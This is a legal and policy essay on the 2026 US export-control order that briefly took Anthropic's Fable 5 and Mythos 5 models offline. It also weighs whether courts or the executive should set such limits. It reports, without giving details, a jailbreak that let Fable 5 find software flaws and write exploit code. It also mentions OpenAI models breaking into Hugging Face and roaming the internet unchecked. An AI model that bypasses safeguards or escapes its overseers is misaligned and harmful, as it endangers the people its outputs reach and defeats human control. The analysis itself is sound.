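# Courts, the Executive and the US Government's Power to Restrict Access to Frontier AI Models

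## The order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

Frontier AI models are the most capable models available at a given time. Most people who use them have only hosted access, which means the model runs on the provider's computers and users send it requests through a website or programming interface without receiving a copy. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

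The withdrawal left the legal question open. US administrations have long controlled exports of weapons, machine tools and computer chips under statutes that give them wide discretion. It is much less clear whether those statutes also let an official decide who may use an AI model. It is also unclear whether the executive branch should settle this on its own judgment, or whether Congress should write limits and judges enforce them.

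### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday, June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it, with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like harmful cybersecurity tasks. The company set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, knowing that they would also stop many harmless requests.

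A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company had notified officials of the coming release several times and that they had not objected. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times story in The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies inside the Commerce Department itself had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch. No rule required that approval. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and it contained no mechanism for stopping a release.

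Two days after the launch, on the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

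The seriousness of the bypass is still disputed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, it said, could reproduce the demonstration code. The comparison is Anthropic's own, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company's position in an open letter on June 14. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relayed a report that officials thought a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

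The 90-minute deadline mentioned in many accounts seems to come from a phone call before the written order, though some later summaries attach it to the order itself. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. A source close to the company gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and described the government's demand as a request. The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded. Sacks said that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that they reluctantly imposed the export control. People close to Anthropic deny that it ever refused to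 fix anything.

The written order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg obtained a copy and quoted the central sentence in a report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office, but not one with a green card.

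Lutnick set no end date for the order and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. He justified it by pointing to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not give the facts behind this concern, and lawyers dispute whether the export statute and regulation he cited cover access to hosted models.

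The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The company did so anyway, saying that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The public had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's older models remained available. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which the law firm HSF Kramer interprets as preparation for complying with the order. If so, Anthropic might be able to comply with another such order while cutting off fewer users.

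Anthropic complied under protest. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially every new release by frontier developers, because nobody can yet build a model that resists all jailbreaks. The company wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, but that this order met none of those conditions.

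### Exemption, withdrawal and return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, where they met officials almost daily, rather than suing. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for his legal basis, his evidence, and his criteria for lifting the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On June 23, a customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court.

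Lutnick first relaxed the order on June 26, writing in a second letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the original restriction. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model only to a short list of approved partners.

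A third letter, dated June 30, ended the controls on both models. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, and three undertakings by Anthropic. Anthropic undertook to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to honour its undertakings. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) points out that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing the control and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the undertakings are not public.

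Anthropic published a longer set of promises on the same day. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry. These commitments are voluntary, but the company called for strong regulation to codify such rules and apply them equally to all frontier developers.

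Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier raises more false alarms during ordinary coding, and blocked requests pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and the researchers may have reached that view only after June 12. If the paraphrase is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the department's order.

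Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on Wednesday, July 1. Lutnick's withdrawal letter and Anthropic's announcement both rule out the June 18 date given on some web pages. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on widening access to its other partners. The company has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

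### What was new about it

Before June 2026, export controls on AI had applied almost entirely to chips. The nearest precedent for controlling a model was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put model weights on the control list. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Trump administration abandoned the rule within months. Even in full force, the rule would have governed the movement of copies, whereas the June order let Commerce control the use of a model whose weights never left Anthropic's servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) identifies this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

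Nolan reported that this was also the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use. The written order covered only foreign persons, and Anthropic shut off access for Americans too as its way of complying. But officials had asked by phone that same afternoon for a complete takedown, so it is fair to say that a US company took a public model offline at the government's direction.

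Commerce has for years sent similar private letters to exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, typically requiring a licence for dealings with particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the authority was not new, but that the letter's breadth was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world and applied to products that had been under no export restriction. The letter also came ten days after the president had signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

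### How an agency comes by such a power

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it by statute. Congress usually writes these statutes in broad terms, and the agency fills in the detail with regulations and applies them to particular cases. If someone with a stake in the matter sues, courts decide whether the agency stayed within what Congress allowed.

The main statute for exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most exports don't need a licence. When one is required, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for approval, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. If a company releases controlled technology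 or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

The June order was an is-informed letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. The requirement takes effect as soon as the company is told, whereas general rules normally take months because agencies publish a draft and invite comment. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences and that this one had not. He added that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

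Someone harmed by an agency's action can usually challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The court can set the action aside if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a step the law requires, or acted arbitrarily, for instance by giving no reasoned explanation. It cannot do so merely because it thinks the policy was unwise. But Congress can bar APA challenges by statute, and the government can argue that it did so in ECRA. If that argument succeeds, a challenger would have to rely on narrower claims that the official plainly exceeded the powers granted by law or violated the Constitution.

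Lawsuits of this sort commonly take a year or more, and the June order lasted 18 days. A challenger that cannot wait can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the government's action while the case goes on. The challenger generally has to show that it is likely to win and that, without the injunction, it will suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. The judge also weighs the harm an injunction would do to the other side and to the public, which the government will say is grave in a national security case. Even after granting an injunction, the judge may rule for the government at the end of the case.

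### Refusing to buy, limiting use, shutting down

Arguments about the government "banning" a model often run together powers that rest on different laws and hurt different people.

The government's mildest power is its power as a customer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that using its products endangered national security, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such a designation can cost a company a great deal of business with the Pentagon and its contractors, but it does not stop a hospital or a student from using the model. Anthropic is fighting the designation in court. Some pages confuse this dispute with the one over the June order. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions, for example, names 10 U.S.C. 3252 as the legal basis of the June order and attributes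 this to Anthropic, but that statute is the basis of the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic's statement on the June order cited no statute by name, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter, both from export law.

Limiting who may use a model goes further, because it affects private dealings to which the government is not a party. Export control is a power of this type. It restricts transactions according to who receives the item, where, and for what purpose. On paper, the June order still allowed American citizens to buy Fable 5 from Anthropic and use it in the United States.

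An order to shut a model down for everyone would be a separate matter, and nobody issued one in writing in June. The caller at 1 p.m. asked for such a shutdown, but no public account mentions a law the caller relied on, and the June 2 executive order provided no legal authority for it.

Yet the letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., though it limited only foreign use, achieved what the caller had asked for, because Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. If the company had had a working identity check, American customers would have kept access to both models. A power to limit use can therefore become a power to shut a model down whenever the provider cannot tell which users are restricted and mistakes carry criminal penalties. In court, the government could argue that it never ordered a shutdown and that Anthropic chose one. A customer could answer that Anthropic had no other way to obey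 an order that took effect at once, since it could not verify nationality.

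## The case for leaving the decision to the executive

Administration officials defend the June order by arguing that a dangerous capability can come to light in a day and that only the executive branch can respond as quickly. Officials also see intelligence that judges and companies don't. The Constitution gives the President the lead in defence and foreign affairs, and Congress has given him broad power over exports. If the President gets it wrong, voters can punish him or his party, which they cannot do to a federal judge or a company's chief executive.

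Much of the detailed argument comes from Anthropic's other dispute with the government, over the Pentagon's supply chain designation. Justice Department lawyers have spent much of 2026 defending that designation in court, and some of their arguments apply to export controls better than others.

### Acting within days

Amazon called officials on the evening of June 11, and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic less than 24 hours later. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that between the call and the letter, the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Congress cannot pass a law that quickly, nor can an agency finish an ordinary rule.

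Events later in the summer made the point more vividly. As Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) recounts, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A regulator who had to hold a hearing first would probably have arrived after it was over. (A licence requirement for foreign users would not have stopped those models either, so the example supports fast emergency powers in general more than it supports this one.)

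The need for speed is a much stronger reason to leave the first days of an order to the executive than the later ones. Lutnick told Anthropic that the licence requirement would apply "until further notice", according to the text News Times reprinted, but an emergency does not require an order with no end date. In section 4713, one of the statutes behind the Pentagon's designation, Congress allowed an agency head who faces an urgent threat to act before telling the supplier. The agency head must then give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgency, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains in upholding that designation.

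A defender of the order can reply that nobody knew on June 12 when the danger would pass. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Lutnick lifted the order within three weeks, but a fixed expiry date would have forced him to guess. This is a fair defense of the order's open-ended length, but a weaker one for not giving Anthropic the reasons, which the department could have done, at least in outline, by the second week.

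Officials can also overstate urgency. According to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' from 'demonstrably false premise'* (2026), Anthropic pointed out in the Pentagon case that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the company a threat while ordering that Claude stay in military use for up to six months. Some of the rush in June came from a lack of preparation. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government uses blunt emergency tools because it has no trusted, standard way to evaluate a frontier model and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem. If Congress or Commerce built such a process, fewer cases would need a same-day letter.

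### What officials know and judges don't

The simpler part of the argument from secrecy is that judges lack information. At a hearing on July 30 in the Pentagon case, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, said that an Anthropic official had questioned the use of the company's product in a military operation. When Judge Rita Lin asked what the question had been, he answered that it was not suitable for the public record. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reports that Harlow also argued that the Pentagon has to trust the supplier of a frontier model, because it cannot take the model apart to check it against the specification, as an inspector can with ordinary military equipment such as a rifle.

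Courts can partly make up for missing information, because a judge can examine sensitive material in private. At the same hearing, Anthropic's lawyer offered to discuss the government's current use of Claude in private. The opacity of the models also limits officials. If they cannot see inside a model, their forecast of what it will do rests on the same kind of outside testing that companies and independent researchers do.

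The other part of the argument, that more evidence doesn't settle how much risk the country should accept, is harder to answer. Even if a judge has seen everything the Commerce Secretary saw, somebody still has to decide whether, say, a 2% chance that a hostile intelligence service gets a serious new cyber tool justifies shutting out every foreign customer. The Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that deference is "at its apex" for predictive security judgments of this sort, Law&Crime reported. A judge who reverses the Secretary on such a question may simply be replacing his tolerance for risk with her own.

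How far this supports the June order depends on what evidence Lutnick had, which is not public. If officials had good intelligence that a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak, as one report suggested, the argument from secrecy is strong. If they had little beyond Amazon's report, the dispute was about how serious one bypass was, which plenty of people outside government could judge. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that the government "makes its own independent assessments" of frontier models, but S&P Global also reported him as saying that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this work, not his bureau. According to Anthropic, that centre's researchers thought the safeguards were extremely strong.

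### Three Supreme Court cases

Lawyers who argue for presidential power in this area usually start with the prosecution of the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation over an arms deal. In 1934 Congress passed a resolution that let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were fighting over the Chaco region, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed the ban the same day. Prosecutors later charged Curtiss-Wright and others with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia. The defendants argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its own power to the President, since he alone decided whether the ban began, whom it exempted and, unless Congress stepped in, when it ended.

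In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President ban arms sales to the countries fighting in the Chaco. Justice George Sutherland assumed, without deciding, that the law's delegation of power would be invalid in purely domestic affairs. In foreign affairs, he held, Congress may leave the President much more discretion, because the President has "confidential sources of information" and may need to keep them secret. Sutherland also called the President the country's "sole organ" in dealings with other nations, with powers that do not depend on any act of Congress.

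Government lawyers like that last passage, but the outcome of the case did not depend on it, because Roosevelt was acting under a resolution of Congress. Sutherland himself added that the President must use the power "in subordination to the applicable provisions of the Constitution". Cotter notes in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp. (1936)* that later justices have not fully adopted Sutherland's broad view, though the executive branch still cites it.

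The second case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a naval base that repaired Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of criminal convictions, two of which he had not disclosed, and his own statements about past drinking problems. Without a clearance he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could not examine the reasons for denying the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun (1988) wrote that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone might behave under pressure, and that an "outside nonexpert body" cannot review its substance or decide what margin of error is acceptable. The board could still check that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had followed the proper steps.

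*Egan* is the best legal support for the argument about risk, but admirers of the decision sometimes leave out its limit. Blackmun wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude on military and national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

*Trump v. Hawaii* concerned a 2017 proclamation that restricted entry by nationals of several countries, on the ground that their governments shared too little information for proper vetting or otherwise posed security risks. The challengers argued that the President had exceeded his statutory power and that his real motive was hostility to Muslims. Chief Justice John Roberts (2018) relied on an immigration statute that lets the President bar foreigners whose entry "would be detrimental to the interests of the United States". The government won 5–4 on both the statute and the Constitution (Hurd and Schwartz, 2018, *The Supreme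 Court Travel Ban Ruling*).

The majority assumed that it could look behind the text of the proclamation to examine its motive, but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to its stated security purpose, which is a very easy test for the government to pass. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of approving a discriminatory policy "all in the name of a superficial claim of national security".

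### Do those cases reach a commercial AI service?

*Curtiss-Wright* is the closest precedent. It involved a private company, a commercial sale and a deal made on American soil, and a government lawyer would say that software able to find and exploit security flaws is more like a machine gun than a word processor. But Congress had decided more beforehand in that case. In 1934 it chose the goods (arms) and the buyers (countries then at war in the Chaco), and left the President to decide whether a ban would help and what exceptions to allow. In June 2026 Lutnick himself chose which goods to restrict and applied the restriction to all foreign buyers.

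*Egan* was about the government's own secrets. Blackmun wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. The Navy was deciding whom to trust with its submarines, whereas Anthropic owned Fable 5 and had put it on sale to the public. For similar reasons, Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* would keep *Egan*'s strong deference for decisions about classified access and military systems, but give the government less leeway when it uses security powers to impose a legal penalty on someone outside government. Supporters of deference can reply that *Egan* rests on the difficulty of prediction, and that predicting what China's military intelligence would do with a model is no easier than predicting what a labourer would do under blackmail. The article concedes part of this, because it reads *Hawaii* as resting on a broader view that security threats are complex and that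 the executive is better equipped to foresee them.

*Hawaii* concerned foreigners seeking to enter the country, a subject on which the justices have long said that judges have little role. The June order affected foreigners already living and working in the United States and, because of how Anthropic had to comply, American customers too. A defender can point out that people in the United States were also harmed in *Hawaii*. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Hawaii* says the Court let some of them sue because the proclamation kept them apart from relatives, but they still lost. So harm to people at home does not by itself make courts stricter. But The Daily Signal's *Trump Lands Big Win as Supreme Court Upholds Travel Ban* quotes Roberts tying the lenient standard to "the admission and exclusion of foreign nationals", which is quite different from restricting access to a chatbot.

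The cases give good support to the claim that courts should be slow to second-guess a security forecast, but much less to the claim that a President could control a commercial AI service without a statute. Congress had authorised the President to act in *Curtiss-Wright* and *Hawaii*, and in *Egan* it had given the board no power to overrule the Navy's judgment. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without authorisation from Congress, and he lost in *Youngstown*. The constitutional argument therefore depends heavily on what Congress has delegated.

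### What Congress handed over

Congress has given presidents broad power over exports since the early years of the republic. In 1936 the Supreme Court listed many examples, starting with a 1794 act that let the President impose an embargo on ships in American ports "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require" and end it when he thought proper. A 1912 resolution let him stop arms exports to any country in the Americas where US weapons were contributing to domestic violence. Legislators repeatedly accepted that they could not foresee which goods would matter or when.

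ECRA continues this tradition. One of its provisions, which Lutnick cited in the June order, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, though otherwise sceptical of the order, acknowledges that Congress also seems to have accepted the deemed export rule. On this view, Congress deliberately gave officials power over technologies that did not yet exist.

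It is much more doubtful that Congress knew it was handing over control of *hosted access*. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover remote use. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which four House members sent to Lutnick, describes his order as "a significant new application of export control authorities".

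The government can reasonably answer that a bill that has passed one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and that members may vote to make explicit a power they believe officials already have. Still, the argument that Congress knowingly delegated the power works well for chips, where Congress has watched BIS use its powers for years. For a hosted model, the argument has to rest on the statute's text, because there was no earlier practice for Congress to approve.

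### Who answers to voters

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, has made the argument from accountability most directly. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, while fifteen supported Anthropic. Its chief legal affairs officer, Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026), said in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that in national defence "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure". Justice Department lawyers had raised a specific version of this concern in March, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*).

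Some officials make the same complaint about judges. When Judge Lin first blocked the Pentagon's action in March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that her ruling "seeks to upend" the President's role as Commander in Chief, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*.

AFPI's position is more moderate. After Lin ruled against the Pentagon again in August, Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he objected that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", and he wants the terms of war left to those "most accountable to the American people". Lin, too, made a concession, writing in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026) that the government is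 "certainly owed deference" on weighty security questions. The 149 former judges who backed Anthropic argued, as Gibson Dunn (2026) summarizes, that ordinary review has no national security exception, and Thayer comes close to conceding this. The serious disagreement is over how much discretion judges should leave officials.

AFPI's argument concerns what the military may demand from its own suppliers, and it does not easily apply to what happened in June. Anthropic was not preventing the armed forces from carrying out a lawful operation when it sold Fable 5 to the public. Someone could accept all of Thayer's statement and conclude that the Pentagon may drop Claude whenever it likes, yet have no view on whether Commerce may cut off a Toronto law firm's access.

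A better version of the argument for export controls is that a company releasing a model with serious offensive cyber ability is also making a national security decision, on behalf of people who never chose the company and cannot vote it out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agrees. Days before the order, he wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky (quoted in Rozenshtein). He also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

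But Congress also answers to voters, so accountability supports elected officials in general and gives the President no special claim over a statute with clear limits. Voters also can't hold officials accountable unless they can see what those officials did. Lutnick acted by private letter, and the public learned what it said only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to S&P Global, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through such letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone.

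The administration did face real accountability. Kessler had taken questions from both parties by mid-July, though only after the order had ended, and the President can dismiss a Commerce Secretary at any time. Elections are an imprecise check on an 18-day order, and a second-term president will not stand for re-election.

### Reading the withdrawal

Defenders of the order can point out that it was withdrawn after talks with Anthropic. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place for Mythos 5, according to Axios. By the time he announced the order's withdrawal four days later, Anthropic had trained a new classifier and made its undertakings, and he referred to the risks "now presented" by the two models, in the statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable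 5 export restrictions*. A judge can uphold an order, strike it down or pause it, but is badly placed to bargain over classifiers. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reported that Kessler told Congress the restrictions were a step towards objective standards across government.

Critics think officials would have struggled to defend the order. The regulation Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet he applied it to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". A customer sued on June 23, and Lutnick began relaxing the order three days later. The timing is at most weak evidence that the lawsuit prompted the change, because Anthropic's staff were already meeting officials almost daily.

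A mismatch in the government's explanations is more telling. The official who spoke to Axios on June 12 said the models had to stay locked down until the government's systems were ready, but Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to Anthropic's safeguards and promises. Both reasons may have mattered from the start, but nobody has said publicly whether the government's systems were hardened.

The withdrawal is good evidence that the executive can reverse itself quickly, but poor evidence about the law, because an agency would have had reasons to settle whether its authority was solid or weak. BIS could resolve part of this uncertainty by publishing the risk evaluations behind the June 12 and June 30 letters, even in redacted form.

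The flexibility also has a downside for other developers, who must consider the chance of receiving a letter like Lutnick's when deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that the White House had just chosen voluntary review and then used the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had". S&P Global reported that when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies had now learned the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they stay outside the scheme.

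## The case for limits set by Congress and enforced by courts

People who want firmer limits on the executive think judges should decide whether the law gives the bureau the tools Kessler mentioned. In their view, an official may do only what Congress or the Constitution has authorised, however good his reasons. They can still accept much of the case for speed and secrecy. An emergency may be a good reason to use a power quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone granted the power.

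### The steel mills and Jackson's three categories

The leading case for this view also began with an order carried out by a Commerce Secretary. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman told Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest, as Anthropic later did, but they also sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave him that power.

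The government's lawyers conceded that two statutes let the President seize property and that he had not met the conditions in either. They called the procedure in one of them "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Black rejected this argument and pointed out that Congress had considered giving presidents a power of emergency seizure in labour disputes in 1947 and had voted it down. Justice Tom Clark reached the same result on the narrower ground that Congress had laid down procedures for this kind of emergency and Truman had to follow them.

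Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's separate one. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject, and the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* summarises his three categories. A President has the most power when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in a "zone of twilight". If he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only by relying on powers the Constitution gives him directly.

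The June order belongs in the first category if ECRA lets Commerce license the use of a hosted model. The government's case would be strongest on narrow facts, for example if officials had evidence that a Russian or Chinese military intelligence service held accounts on Fable 5 and Lutnick had restricted those accounts. The regulation he cited deals with roughly that kind of user. He would also have had a fairly secure legal basis for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the "cleanest fit" for export law.

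The second category would apply if Congress never addressed the remote use of software like this. The government would then have to rely on the President's own constitutional powers, and its case would be strongest during an attack. If a foreign military had been using Mythos 5 that evening to break into American defence networks, a court might well accept that the Commander in Chief could cut off its access. The same power would much less plausibly justify barring a Canadian engineer in San Francisco from using the model. Lutnick also cited only export law, and a Commerce Secretary has no constitutional powers of his own.

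The order would fall into the third category if Congress had ruled out such a control, or had required a procedure that Lutnick skipped. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, notes that ECRA requires interagency review, and Kessler has said the June letter did not go through the licensing process. If a judge read the statute to require that review for private letters too, the order would start to resemble Truman's seizure. The House's January vote on remote access is weaker evidence against the order than the 1947 refusal was against the seizure, because only one chamber voted, and it voted to grant a power like the one Lutnick claimed.

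Most of the real argument is between the first category and the third, so the outcome depends largely on who interprets ECRA.

### Loper Bright and unclear statutes

For forty years, the law would have favoured Commerce. Under the rule from the 1984 *Chevron* case, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes how the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 and told judges to use their independent judgment.

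Chief Justice Roberts based that ruling, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, on the text of the APA. In 1946 Congress directed courts reviewing an agency to "decide all relevant questions of law" and to defer only on the agency's policy choices and findings of fact. Roberts also accepted that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for instance by letting it do what is "appropriate". The court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

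Under this approach, a judge reviewing the June order would decide for herself what counts as an "export" under ECRA. She would probably give officials much more room to decide whether a particular model is essential to national security. The distinction matters for BIS because so much of its work rests on the broad phrase "national security." *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) examines this problem in the bureau's practice of citing national security when it adds foreign parties to its trade blacklist.

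*Loper Bright* gives a challenger only modest help, for two reasons. First, much of the relevant law is in regulations that BIS wrote itself, including the definition of a "release" of technology, and *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) kept a limited form of deference for an agency's reading of its own unclear regulations. BIS might struggle to qualify for that deference, because the Harvard Law Review points out that it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and judges give little weight to an interpretation that an agency has just changed. Second, Roberts relied on the APA, and the government can argue that Congress excluded export controls from APA review.

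### When judges want clearer words from Congress

The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle for the executive. When officials rely on general words in a statute to take a step of great economic or political consequence, judges who follow the doctrine rule against the government unless Congress has clearly authorised that step.

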